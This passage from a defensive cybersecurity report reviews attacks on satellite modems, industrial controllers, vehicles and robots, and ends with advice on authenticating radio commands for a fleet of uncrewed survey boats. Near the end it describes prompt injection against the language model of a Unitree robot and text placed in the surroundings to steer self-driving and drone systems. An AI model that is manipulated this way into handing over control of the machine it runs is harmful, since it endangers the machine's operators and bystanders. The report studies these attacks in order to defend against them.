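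Viasat's engineers found the overwritten memory within 36 hours, according to Thinkst's *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*, a summary of that talk, but repair took much longer. Viasat said a factory reset could fully restore the modems, but by late March it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was the quickest way to get many customers back online. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a database kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. An over-the-air update can't reach a modem that no longer connects, and an uncrewed survey boat has nobody aboard to plug in a replacement.

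### The turbines that kept turning

In the best-known case of damage outside Ukraine, some 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon lost the satellite connection that technicians used to monitor and control them. The turbines switched to automatic operation and kept generating electricity, so The Record's description of this as a "malfunction" is too strong.

Together the turbines had a capacity of about 11 gigawatts, so an actual shutdown could have been serious. Germany's information security office reported no effect on the grid, because the grid operators had other ways to communicate. Slowik points out that press reports placed the turbines in "Central Europe", so the German assessment may not cover all of them. Slowik calls the connection outage brief, while CCDCOE reports that it lasted several weeks. The longer figure fits better with how slowly replacement modems arrived,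 though some turbines may have reconnected much sooner than others.

Viasat didn't know that a large wind farm depended on its service. It sold the service through distributors, so it had no direct relationship with the users. *Viasat Ukraine Case Study* notes that the company didn't know how they were using their modems. This matters to a fleet operator because providers choose whom to reconnect first. Viasat gave priority to critical infrastructure and humanitarian work, but it could prioritize only the customers it could identify.

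Autonomy also acted as a safeguard for the turbines. They could run without instructions, so when the modems failed, their owners lost oversight but little electricity. Slowik still considers the loss of monitoring unacceptable for critical infrastructure. He worries more about a patient intruder who leaves the link working and uses it to reach the turbines. There is no evidence that anyone did this through KA-SAT.

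### Where the accounts differ

In its account of 30 March 2022, Viasat said the attacker had issued "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. It said it had found no sign of tampering with the modems' firmware and no evidence that anyone had used or compromised its standard update process.

The SentinelOne researchers published their analysis the next day and doubted this account. They argued that ordinary commands were unlikely to have wrecked so many modems, and that a hostile program sent through the management system would explain the damage better. Their candidate was a file that someone in Italy had uploaded on 15 March to VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files. Viasat then confirmed that this was the program, and that a legitimate management command had run it on the modems. Viasat's earlier statement had been right about the command but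 had left out the malicious code.

It is less clear whether the attack involved the update process. Viasat's 2022 statement suggests it did not, but in 2023 Colaluca said that the intruder had used the server that delivered updates. Both statements can be true if the intruder used that server to send a file outside the usual firmware release process. If this inference is right, a modem whose firmware images all had valid signatures would still have run AcidRain, because it received a management command to do so.

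It is also unclear how the intruder got in. Viasat first blamed a "misconfiguration" in the VPN device. In Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022), the security researcher Ruben Santamarta speculated, and said he was speculating, that this was a polite term for missing security fixes. He pointed to leaks and attacks in 2021 involving the brand of equipment that Skylogic used. Colaluca later said that the intruder had not used a previously unknown flaw or a default password, and that Viasat still didn't know how the intruder had gained access. The company had considered whether an insider was involved. The simplest explanation is that somebody obtained a real password and that the VPN was misconfigured to require nothing else, but Viasat hasn't confirmed this.

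Slowik disagrees with the earlier accounts mainly about the flood of traffic. A modem joining the network requests an address from a central server. The attackers sent that server more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so it couldn't answer modems that were trying to reconnect. They also sent messages that made the network disconnect particular modems, and when engineers blocked one kind of message, the attackers switched to another. The network apparently accepted these messages because they came through modems that had logged in properly. Limiting each modem's requests and checking that any message about a modem came from that modem would probably have weakened the attack.

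Slowik thinks at least two teams were at work. The wiper, AcidRain, came through the management network and needed little technical knowledge of KA-SAT. The flood came from customers' equipment, started earlier in some forms, and required a detailed understanding of the network. The teams also don't seem to have coordinated. This argument is reasonable, but one well-staffed organization could also produce these differences in method and timing. Britain, the United States and the EU attributed the whole operation to Russia in May 2022. Slowik finds it reasonable to link AcidRain to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, but sees too little evidence to say who ran the flood.

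He also concludes that the flood was the longest-lasting and most damaging part of the attack. It did last longest, continuing for weeks, but "most damaging" is doubtful. The wiper disabled tens of thousands of modems, while the flood mainly prevented modems that still worked or had been repaired from getting back online. Whichever did more damage, the two attacks call for different defences, because a provider with a perfectly protected VPN could still be vulnerable to the flood.

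In 2024 analysts found AcidPour, a variant of AcidRain that can erase many more kinds of device, including PC-type computers running Linux. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used it. But many machines have a control computer of this type, which is one more reason to separate the control computer from the modem.

### The attacks on Iranian ships

In March 2025 a group called Lab Dookhtegan claimed to have cut the communications of 116 Iranian ships, 50 belonging to the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 to the Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines. Neither company commented, and nobody could verify the claim independently, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications*.

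Cydome told TradeWinds that there was no additional evidence of the attack and that reports relied on the group's past credibility. It still suggested a possible method. Earlier research had shown that attackers could find ships' satellite modems with a search engine for internet-connected devices and log in with factory-set passwords. Cydome was guessing about an attack it couldn't confirm, though some retellings present this method as what happened.

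The second claim, in August, was smaller and more detailed. The group said it had disrupted 64 ships belonging to the same two companies, 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships. It told Iran International that it had got in through Fanava, a Tehran company that provides satellite communications (*Hackers disrupt communications of dozens of Iranian oil and cargo ships*, 2025). It said it had gained full control of the ships' modems and stopped Falcon, the program that ran their satellite links.

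This time the group published screenshots and logs. *Lab Dookhtegan hacking group disrupts communications on dozens of Iranian ships* (Paganini, 2025) relies on blogger Nariman Gharib's examination of this material. The material reportedly shows very old modem software, a spreadsheet of unencrypted passwords, and commands that overwrote six storage areas, including the recovery data. If that is accurate, crews could not simply reset the modems, and each would need a complete reinstallation.

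Little outside evidence supports the group's claims. The Maritime Executive's *Hackers Disable Iranian Merchant Shipping Communications* (2025) reports that an Israeli maritime security company examined the group's methods and found the claims credible. That makes the attack plausible but doesn't confirm that 64 ships lost communications. The shipping companies did not acknowledge any effect on their operations, but they had as much reason to play down the attack as the group had to exaggerate it. Fanava hadn't responded to Iran International's questions.

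Gharib also argues that the group spent five months inside the network, since the email logs date back to May and June. But those dates show when emails passed through the system, and an intruder who arrived in August could have copied old logs. The claim that the attack disabled AIS, the ships' position broadcasts, should also be treated with caution. Ships send these by their own short-range radio, so disabling the satellite modem wouldn't normally stop them, although it could stop position reports sent by satellite. Because ships have their own radio, Paganini is probably also wrong that the crews couldn't call for help.

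Most likely, the group gained access through a provider's systems in August and controlled and damaged some of the ships' modems, though the number of ships is uncertain. The March claim is weaker. If the August material is genuine, current software and properly protected passwords would have made the attack much harder. A backup link from another provider would have kept the ships in contact.

### Newer incidents and flaws in modems

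The group that claimed to have attacked the Emirati company Space42 in March 2026 also named the satellite service providers Yahsat and Thuraya among its targets. Via Satellite reports that the group published photographs of a Yahsat contract and of space system designs, and claimed to have intercepted communications. The video of somebody deleting files is good evidence that the group reached Space42's office systems, but it doesn't show that anyone could send orders to customers' modems. The designs could still help somebody plan a more serious attack.

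A satellite service can also fail its users at a bad moment for reasons other than a cyberattack. In November 2026, *Space CISOs Sound Alarm on Starlink Disruption in Ukraine* (Bernstein, 2026) reported on a disruption that had left Ukrainian forces without Starlink. Security chiefs from the space industry responded by calling for clear service terms and sovereign control. Whatever the cause, the users had the same problem as after a cyberattack, because they depended on a network that somebody else ran.

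The modems also have flaws. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, Lenders, Willbold and Bisping showed in *Breaking the Beam* that an attacker on the ground can transmit directly to a satellite modem. A satellite antenna is most sensitive in the direction it points, but it also picks up signals more weakly from other directions, through side beams. From within a side beam, the researchers could exploit flaws in a modem's software and protocols, for instance to reset it remotely.

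A false satellite signal can therefore reach the boat's upward-facing antenna without coming from above. The attacker still has to be in the right place near each antenna, so the main worry is a harbour where many of the boats dock. Better modem software would fix the flaws, but the company would depend on the modem's maker to write it and on the provider to install it.

### Did the satellites deliver malicious code?

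In the KA-SAT attack, the satellite relayed the AcidRain malware to the modems, as it did everything else the provider sent them. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the satellite itself. They got in through a login page in Turin. In the Iranian case, the reported entry point was also a company's systems on land.

Stronger encryption between the satellite and the modems would not have stopped AcidRain, because the provider's own equipment would have encrypted the wiper along with the normal traffic. A harder-to-jam signal or a better-protected satellite would not have stopped it either, since all of these measures would have left the VPN as weak as before.

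The side-beam research and later incidents at Viasat are reasons to ask about radio attacks too, after the questions about the management network. Colaluca said that, in the year after the attack, Viasat had seen "several incidents in the RF domain", meaning interference with its radio signals. He gave no details, except that improved security seemed to have thwarted them.

### What to ask a provider

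A European customer can reasonably expect a provider to answer the questions below. ENISA notes that EU rules now treat space as an essential sector and impose strict cybersecurity requirements on it. A provider may refuse to share network diagrams, which would help an attacker, but it can answer most of the questions without them.

| Question | Worrying answer | Reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the management network? | "A partner, so we'd have to check with them." | Skylogic ran KA-SAT's ground segment for Viasat. |
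| What does an administrator need to log in from outside? | "A strong password." | One working login was enough in Turin. |
| Who responds to repeated failed logins, and how fast? | "We review the logs every month." | KA-SAT's operators had about half a day. |
| How many modems can one order reach? | "All of them, immediately." | Large numbers of modems failed within 45 minutes. |
| Will a modem run any file the management network sends? | "We sign all our firmware." | AcidRain needed no change to the firmware. |
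| Can one customer's equipment disconnect another's? | "Only our customers can connect." | The flood came from customers' equipment. |
| How old is our modems' software, and how do you store their passwords? | "We'd have to look in the spreadsheet." | The Fanava material reportedly shows both problems. |
| Has anyone tested the modem against hostile radio signals? | "The antenna points at the sky." | Side beams let in signals from the ground. |
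| How do we restore a modem that can't connect? | "We'll send you a new one." | Nobody is aboard to install it. |
| Do you know what our modems are for? | "Your distributor handles that." | Viasat didn't know about the wind farm. |
| Will you tell us about a break-in that doesn't interrupt service? | "We notify customers of outages." | A careful intruder keeps the service running. |
| When may you suspend our service? | "When we consider it necessary." | The fleet needs time to switch to another link. |

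The answer about signed firmware is the easiest to accept by mistake because it covers only part of the risk. Signatures on firmware protect the modem against a false firmware image, but the operator also needs to know whether an administrator can make the modem run something else, such as a diagnostic program or a script, and whether the modem checks a signature on that too.

A limit on orders would have helped a great deal on KA-SAT. If the management system could change no more than 500 modems an hour, an intruder would need 80 hours to reach 40,000, and engineers would probably notice long before then. But an intruder who controls the management network can also change its settings, so the limit is much more useful if raising it requires approval from a second person on a separate system. The survey company should also ask for a lower limit for its own boats, since 500 an hour would still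 let an intruder disable all 200 in less than half an hour.

Some providers may offer mathematical evidence instead of answers. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* reports that Viasat now tests its network with Argo, a tool from the company Atalanta that combines AI with mathematical analysis of software. Viasat's chief of cyber strategy said Argo ensures the network can withstand future attacks and produces the mathematics to support that claim. This could improve on ordinary testing, which tries only some of the possible inputs. However, a proof covers only the properties someone chose to prove. If an intruder with a stolen login gives a permitted order, the software can carry it out exactly as specified, so the operator should ask whether the proof covers the damage one administrator's account could do.

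## Learning from attacks on industrial controllers, vehicles and robots

The KA-SAT attack stopped at the modems. In the cases below, attackers or researchers reached machinery, such as sewage pumps, a car's transmission or a steam turbine. The table compares how they got in, whether they installed code or only sent commands, what happened physically, and which missing checks mattered most.

| Case | Way in | Code or commands | Physical result | Missing checks |
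|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Stolen radio equipment | Commands | Sewage spills | Authentication of radio messages |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Stolen remote logins | Commands, then firmware | Blackout lasting hours | Second login factor, signed firmware |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 (demonstration) | Mobile network | Firmware, then commands | Car lost power on a highway | Isolation between devices, signed firmware |
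| Triton, 2017 | Company network | Code in safety controllers | Plant shutdowns | Key switch left in the wrong position |
| Unitree robots, 2025 (demonstration) | Bluetooth | Code | Robot restarted | Separate keys, safe handling of settings |
| Polish wind and solar sites, 2025 | Gateway open to the internet | Corrupted firmware | Lost contact, power still flowing | Signed firmware, changed passwords |
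| Polish heat plant, 2025 | Private mobile network | Commands, as far as anyone knows | Turbine stopped | Isolation between devices |

Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, isn't in the table because it spread largely by USB stick and over local networks, which makes it a poor example of wireless delivery.

### Maroochy: orders from a stolen radio

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, controlled its sewage pumping stations by radio. The newly installed control system had many unexplained faults from late January to 23 April 2000, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment. Vitek Boden caused them. He was a former consultant on the project who had failed to get a full-time job with the council. Tofino Security's *Case Profile* reports that Boden used a stolen radio, a controller and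 the control software.

Boden sent unauthorized commands on at least 46 occasions. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* puts the spill at 800,000 litres of raw sewage, and Tofino Security at up to a million. It polluted parks, rivers and a hotel, and killed marine life. At one point Boden also shut an investigator out of the network, who could then neither monitor nor control the system. A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

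As far as the public record shows, Boden didn't install his own program on the stations. They accepted his commands because they didn't verify who had sent a radio message. Authentication tags would have kept out a stranger with a radio, but they might not have stopped Boden, whose equipment could have held a valid key. The council would also have needed to cancel the keys in any missing equipment. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, describe the attacker as knowledgeable and the attack as targeted, so the case doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same.

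### Ukraine: firmware that delayed the repair

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had infected office computers through emailed documents and had stolen logins for remote access, which required no second factor. They then opened circuit breakers through the distributors' control software. The Slovak security company ESET attributes the attack to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit that some analysts also link to AcidRain.

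The attackers also loaded malicious firmware onto converters, the devices that connect older substation equipment to the control network. The converters stopped working, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand. They restored power within hours, but the distributors had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

The commands caused the blackout, and the firmware made it harder to end. If the converters had checked firmware signatures, the distributors would have kept remote control, but the blackout would still have happened. The distributors could reach each substation by van. If the survey boats' engine controllers accepted unsigned firmware, an attacker could disable them in the same way, and the company would have to send a ship to reach the boats.

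### The Jeep Cherokee: a separation that failed

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist drove it along a highway near St. Louis. They interfered with the transmission until the car slowed to a crawl. Later, at low speed in a car park, they disabled the brakes.

Miller and Valasek got in through the car's entertainment unit, which was connected to the Sprint mobile network. Other devices on that network could reach the unit, and one of its services required no password. The unit could not send commands directly to the brakes or the transmission, because a separate chip stood between it and the car's internal network. But the unit could update that chip's firmware, and the chip didn't check updates for a valid signature. Miller and Valasek installed modified firmware on the chip and then sent false messages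 to the car's controllers, which accepted them.

The car's designers had separated the entertainment system from the driving controls, but the separation depended on a chip that an attacker could reprogram through the entertainment system. The survey company should check for the same weakness in whatever device separates the boat's modem from its control computer.

Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer, so the recall alone would have left many cars vulnerable for a long time. Sprint, however, blocked the hostile traffic inside its own network, which protected the cars whether or not their owners had installed the fix. When a fleet has a serious flaw, asking the communications provider to block hostile traffic may therefore help sooner than a software update.

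### Triton: code in the safety controllers

A safety controller is a separate computer that shuts down an industrial process if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017 attackers put their own code into safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They had moved through the company's network to a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but staff had left it in the programming position. The code, which researchers named Triton, ran in the controllers' working memory and could have let the attackers disable the plant's protection later. In August a mistake by the attackers caused a mismatch between a controller's redundant processors. The controller shut the plant down, as designed, and this exposed the attack. An earlier shutdown, in June, had reportedly been taken for an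 ordinary fault.

A key switch protects a plant well because a remote attacker can't turn it. The survey boats have nobody aboard to turn one, so the nearest equivalent is a small safety computer that accepts new software only through a cable in harbour. The company couldn't fix a fault in that software until the boat returned, which is a good reason to keep the program very simple.

### Poland: corrupted firmware at thirty sites

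On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, somebody attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large combined heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, concludes that one attacker carried out all the attacks. It compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

Each farm feeds the grid through a usually unstaffed substation that the grid operator supervises remotely. At every affected site, the attacker came in through a device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway. As at KA-SAT, the login required no second factor. Some gateways had also gone long periods without fixes for known flaws. The attacker reset the gateways afterwards and destroyed most of the logs, so it is unclear how they first got in. CERT Polska notes that companies in this industry often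 use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen login could have given access to several substations.

Most of the affected farms used Hitachi controllers to link the substation to the grid operator. The attacker logged in with factory-set credentials and loaded a genuine version of Hitachi's firmware that had been altered to crash the processor as soon as it started. The controllers then restarted over and over. Unlike AcidRain, the file didn't contain a working program of the attacker's own, but it disabled the devices just as effectively. None of the sites used that version of the firmware, so the attacker had probably obtained it elsewhere and prepared the file in advance.

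A working signature check would have rejected the file. Hitachi offered one, but three of the four firmware versions at the farms were too old to include it. The fourth had it, but it was off by default and nobody had switched it on. Even switching it on might not have been enough, because that version also had a flaw, fixed in a later release, that let an attacker bypass the check. A fleet operator who asks whether a product supports signed updates could get a truthful "yes" for every one of the newer controllers, even with the check switched off. It is better to ask for proof that a particular machine, running its current software, rejects an altered file.

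The attacker damaged other equipment without installing firmware. On controllers made by the Polish company Mikronika, the attacker used factory-set credentials to delete all the files. At two sites, the attacker also used a built-in account to disable protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. That account would have been off if the installer had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

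The local control-screen computers provide the best evidence that basic precautions work. Many still had a password from their original installation, and the attacker used it to run a wiper that analysts call DynoWiper. Where the computer had a different password, the attacker tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. The attack was the same at these sites, so the different password probably prevented the damage.

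The farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity. CERT Polska says the attacker had enough access to risk disrupting generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. Dragos, which sells industrial security services, points out in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* (2026) that small sites often have tight budgets and fall outside the rules that apply to large plants. It adds that many small sites with standard configurations let an attacker repeat the same attack. A fleet of two hundred identical survey boats would offer the same opportunity.

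The attack on the large heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, mostly failed. The attacker had been active in the plant's network for months and controlled privileged accounts. But the plant's security software monitored decoy files, and when the wiper began to alter them, the software stopped it on more than 100 computers. The attacker tried modified versions later that day, which also failed.

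### Poland: from a wind farm to a turbine

A second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, did suffer a physical disruption when its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. on the same day. A contractor's engineers were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's staff assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks. CERT Polska took more than three months to work out what had happened and published the results on 8 August 2026, according to its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

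The attack had started at a wind farm whose substation had a mobile router connected to the grid operator's private mobile network. The operator required its communication with the substation's controller to use a simple serial link, which made the operator's own systems harder to attack. But no rule covered the router's administration page, which an intruder on the farm's network could reach. The installer had changed the router's factory password, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* could not establish how the attacker got past the new one.

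From the router, the attacker could reach devices at other companies' sites, because the private network allowed its devices to connect to one another. One was a controller at the heat plant. It still had its factory-set credentials and was also connected to the plant's internal network. The attacker searched the private network from 18 December and spent about a week exploring the plant.

On 29 December the attacker used ordinary commands to stop several Siemens controllers and locked them with a password. There is no evidence that the attacker installed a new control program, but the record is incomplete. The plant's staff restored the controllers by resetting them and reloading backups, which kept the outage short but erased the controllers' logs. They began at about 7:30 a.m., but the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10 and, with more determination, might have undone the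 repairs. It is safer to cut off the intruder's connection first, save copies of the logs if there is time, and then restore the machines.

The most important missing safeguard was isolation between devices on the private mobile network. The carrier could have blocked the wind farm's router from contacting the heat plant. CERT Polska asked other users of such networks and found that this lack of isolation was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in other countries. It says this was the first known attack to use a private mobile network in this way.

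CERT Polska advises companies to treat a private mobile network that they don't control as if it were the internet. They should allow only the connections that a machine needs, hide administration pages, monitor the traffic, and send logs to a central system. The same advice applies to the survey boats, because their satellite provider may also sell a "private" network. The company shouldn't rely on that label, and can put two test modems on the network to see whether one can contact the other.

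### Who attacked Poland

Security companies at first blamed Sandworm. ESET attributed DynoWiper to the group with medium confidence, because the wiper and the way it was distributed resembled Sandworm's earlier work and because Sandworm often attacks energy companies. ESET said one reason for doubt was that Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland had been covert or disguised as ransomware. With moderate confidence, Dragos blamed a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm.

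CERT Polska disagreed. It found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of a different group, known by names such as Static Tundra and Berserk Bear. It considered the similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's older tools too weak to identify the author. No one had publicly linked this second group to a destructive attack before, which is weak evidence against CERT Polska's view.

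On 13 July 2026 the UK and EU member states jointly attributed the attack to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* said that Centre 16 had sabotaged Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. The Polish government welcomed the EU's announcement in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). Moscow has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

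These views may be partly compatible. ESET's claim covers only the wiper, and it allows that another group could have prepared the way. *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* reported that in June 2026 ESET still attributed the wiper to Sandworm. The technical evidence on the break-in favours Centre 16, and the governments may have unpublished intelligence. Sandworm's involvement is still possible, but the public case for it is weaker.

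Politicians have also disagreed about how close the attack came to succeeding. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that the system was never at risk, while a senior minister said that Poland had come "very close" to a blackout. The UK statement says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, but CERT Polska gives a similar figure for customers who receive heat from the large plant. The technical analysis supports Tusk's account, at least for the wind and solar sites.

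A fleet operator can act before settling any of this. On the day of the sanctions, the United States and agencies from a dozen allied countries warned that Centre 16 was searching the internet for devices with default or weak credentials. Changing those credentials also protects against Sandworm and anyone else who tries them.

### Unitree: one key for every robot

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots, which owners set up by sending them a Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could use this feature to take complete control of several models.

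IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that Unitree robots encrypted their setup messages with built-in keys that had become public. Anyone with the keys could easily pass the robots' permission check. A robot could also run text in the Wi-Fi settings as a command, with full privileges. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, confirm that every unit shared the same keys. Separate keys would have limited an attacker to one robot at a time. Treating the Wi-Fi name as plain text would have prevented the takeover even if the attacker had the right key.

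The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said a real attacker could install a hidden program and block future firmware updates. Unitree had stopped answering the researchers in July, but nine days after the disclosure it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Until then, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network, but said they would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

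*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a later demonstration in which a reporter watched Shipei Qu of the security company Darknavy take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. A robotics engineer told the reporter that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control enabled, to make debugging and rapid changes easier. Carmakers usually turn such functions off in finished products.

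### Could malicious code spread by radio?

Makris and Finisterre called the Bluetooth flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others without human help. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) says only that the attack "could potentially become wormable". At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, a compromised robot infected a second one that had no network connection, according to OODA Loop. This shows that one robot can infect another at close range, but not that code can keep spreading through a large group on its own. No one has reported such an outbreak.

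Whether code keeps spreading depends on how many machines each infected machine infects before somebody repairs it. If *n* is the number of vulnerable machines it can reach and *p* is the chance of infecting each one, the average is *n* × *p*. The outbreak can grow if this average is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A warehouse robot with 20 vulnerable neighbours would need a 5% chance of infecting each of them to reach 1. If the infected robot is alone in a laboratory, the outbreak ends there unless somebody moves the robot. An outbreak over Bluetooth is therefore plausible within one building, but Bluetooth's short range would make it hard for the code to spread further.

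Planta and colleagues seem to overstate the threat when they call the spread of their hypothetical worm between satellites with identical radio modules "effectively unstoppable" once it has begun. One of the modules they examined flies on at least 64 active satellites, out of about 12,100 in orbit in April 2025. If satellites met at random, an infected satellite would meet another with that module only about once in every 190 encounters. Other modules may share some of its flaws, but the worm would still be unable to infect most satellites it encountered.

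The meetings would also be short. Suppose that a ground station's antenna collects 30 times as much signal as a small satellite's all-direction antenna. By the same square law, a transmission that the ground station can receive from 1,700 km away would reach another satellite only within about 310 km. Two satellites that cross at 10 km/s stay that close for at most about a minute. At 9.6 kbit/s, they could transfer about 70 kB in that time, enough for commands or a small program but far less than the boats' 40 MB control program. Satellites that fly in formation stay close together for much longer. If a worm ever spreads in orbit, it will probably do so within one operator's group of identical satellites.

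Another difference is that every Unitree robot accepted the same key, while satellite operators can each choose their own. A satellite worm would then need a new key for each operator or a flaw that makes the key unnecessary. Planta and colleagues found weak authentication in some modules, so separate keys can't be relied on to stop a worm. They also found that none of the modules had a fallback that would survive deliberate tampering. The satellite worm is much less likely than the robot worm, but recovery from it would be much harder, since an owner can switch off an infected robot and repair it by hand.

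Malicious code can spread between devices at any distance if a mobile or satellite network lets them connect to one another. Miller and Valasek pointed out in 2015 that an infected car could have searched Sprint's network for other vulnerable cars, wherever they were. In Poland a human attacker moved in much the same way from a router at a wind farm to a controller at a distant heat plant. The attacker didn't use a worm, but one could have taken the same route. Isolating the devices from one another reduces *n* to zero, however many flaws they share.

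### What carries over to machines that use AI

AI played little part in most of these attacks, and the same methods would work against a machine that uses it. A survey boat with a good obstacle-recognition model will still drift if its engine controller loads corrupted firmware. The company should therefore replace factory passwords, secure open networks and require signed firmware before it addresses unusual attacks on the model.

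In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu and two colleagues reported that a single spoken or written sentence could manipulate the language model on a Unitree humanoid robot and lead to full control of the robot's computer. Together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this put any of the company's internet-connected robots at risk. If the language model runs under an account that can't install software or change security settings, an attacker who fools it gains only the powers it already had. This is safer than relying on a filter for hostile sentences, which might help but can't anticipate every way to phrase a request.

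Some attacks on AI need no foreign code. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers steered self-driving and drone-landing systems by placing text in their surroundings. The software was intact, so signature checks would not have detected the attacks. A limit on the machine's movements that doesn't depend on the model could help, but it has to be close to the motors, because Darknavy's researchers bypassed the robot's official controller and operated the motors directly.

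CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the wiper used against the Polish manufacturer. The wiper contained nonsensical comments, and a technique apparently meant to speed up the destruction slowed it down. The code dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer models can write.

AI could also make attacks harder to recognize. People at first blamed ordinary faults for the trouble at Maroochy, the first Triton shutdown and the stopped Polish turbine. If a boat swerves for no clear reason, its operator could even more easily blame the AI model, because models sometimes make strange mistakes without being attacked. Before retraining the model, the company should check the boat's hashes and command records for signs of tampering.

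## Authenticating commands sent by radio

The pumping stations at Maroochy carried out false commands because they didn't check who had sent them. An authentication tag on every command lets the receiver make that check. The technique is decades old and adds only a few bytes to each message, but many satellites in orbit don't use it, and some use a weak version.

### What a protected order contains

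Suppose the survey company's control room orders boat 17 to hold its position. The control room gives the order a number, 501, one higher than the last. It uses boat 17's own secret key to compute a tag from the order and the number, then sends the order, number and tag.

Boat 17 checks the tag and then the number. If the last order it accepted was number 500, it accepts 501. An attacker who recorded order 480 can replay it with its genuine tag, but the boat rejects it because 480 is too low. The tag has to cover the number as well as the order, or the attacker could put a higher number on the old recording.

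Radio links lose messages, so the boat accepts any number within a window, for example 501 to 550, rather than only the next one. If the window is too small, a run of lost messages can leave the boat rejecting orders from its own control room. A counter also doesn't stop an attacker from delaying an order. An attacker who blocks order 501 and keeps a copy can deliver it hours later, as long as the boat hasn't accepted a higher number by then. An expiry time inside the authenticated part of the order solves this, provided the boat doesn't rely on GPS alone for the time, since false GPS signals can shift its clock.

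Space agencies protect command links in much the same way. Their common standard, Space Data Link Security, comes from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), whose members include NASA, the European Space Agency and the Chinese and Russian agencies. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) gives the reasoning behind it. Only the mission's control centre and the satellite hold the keys, so the ground station between them, which may belong to another agency, can relay protected orders but can't forge them.

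The survey boats need the same arrangement, because their orders cross the satellite provider's network. The control computer should check the tag itself, because if the modem checked it and passed on untagged orders, an intruder who took over the modem could command the boat.

Whether to encrypt commands as well as authenticate them depends on what they reveal. CCSDS's recommended settings authenticate commands without encrypting them, but encrypt and authenticate the data a satellite sends back. Authentication alone permits a simpler algorithm. The recommended encryption method needs a starting value that never repeats under the same key, and one repetition can undermine its security. In *On Requirements & Concepts for TT&C Link Key Management*, Bader (2024), who works for Airbus, wants commands encrypted too, because an old command may contain something sensitive. This seems right for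 the boats, because their commands show where a client is surveying, and a message that delivers a new key must be secret in any case.

Many users of satellite links do not encrypt their traffic. For *Don't Look Up* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues at two American universities pointed about $800 worth of consumer equipment at geostationary satellites from a roof in San Diego. About half of the links they examined carried unencrypted internet traffic, including phone calls, text messages and the internal traffic of companies and military users. The researchers only received signals, and these carried users' data rather than the commands that control the satellites. But a company that controls machines over an unencrypted link could be broadcasting its passwords to anyone with a suitable receiver across a continent.

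### How long the tag should be

Two of the three satellite radio modules that Planta and colleagues studied use tags of only 32 bits. An attacker without the key could send the same order repeatedly, with a different tag each time, until one matched. There are 2³² possible tags, about 4.3 billion. Planta and colleagues calculate that trying them all at 50 Mbit/s would take under 10 hours, which implies packets of about 50 bytes. The other times below are for packets of the same size.

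| Tag length | Link speed | Time to try every tag |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 50 Mbit/s | Under 10 hours |
| 32 bits | 9.6 kbit/s | About 6 years |
| 128 bits | 50 Mbit/s | About 10²⁶ years |

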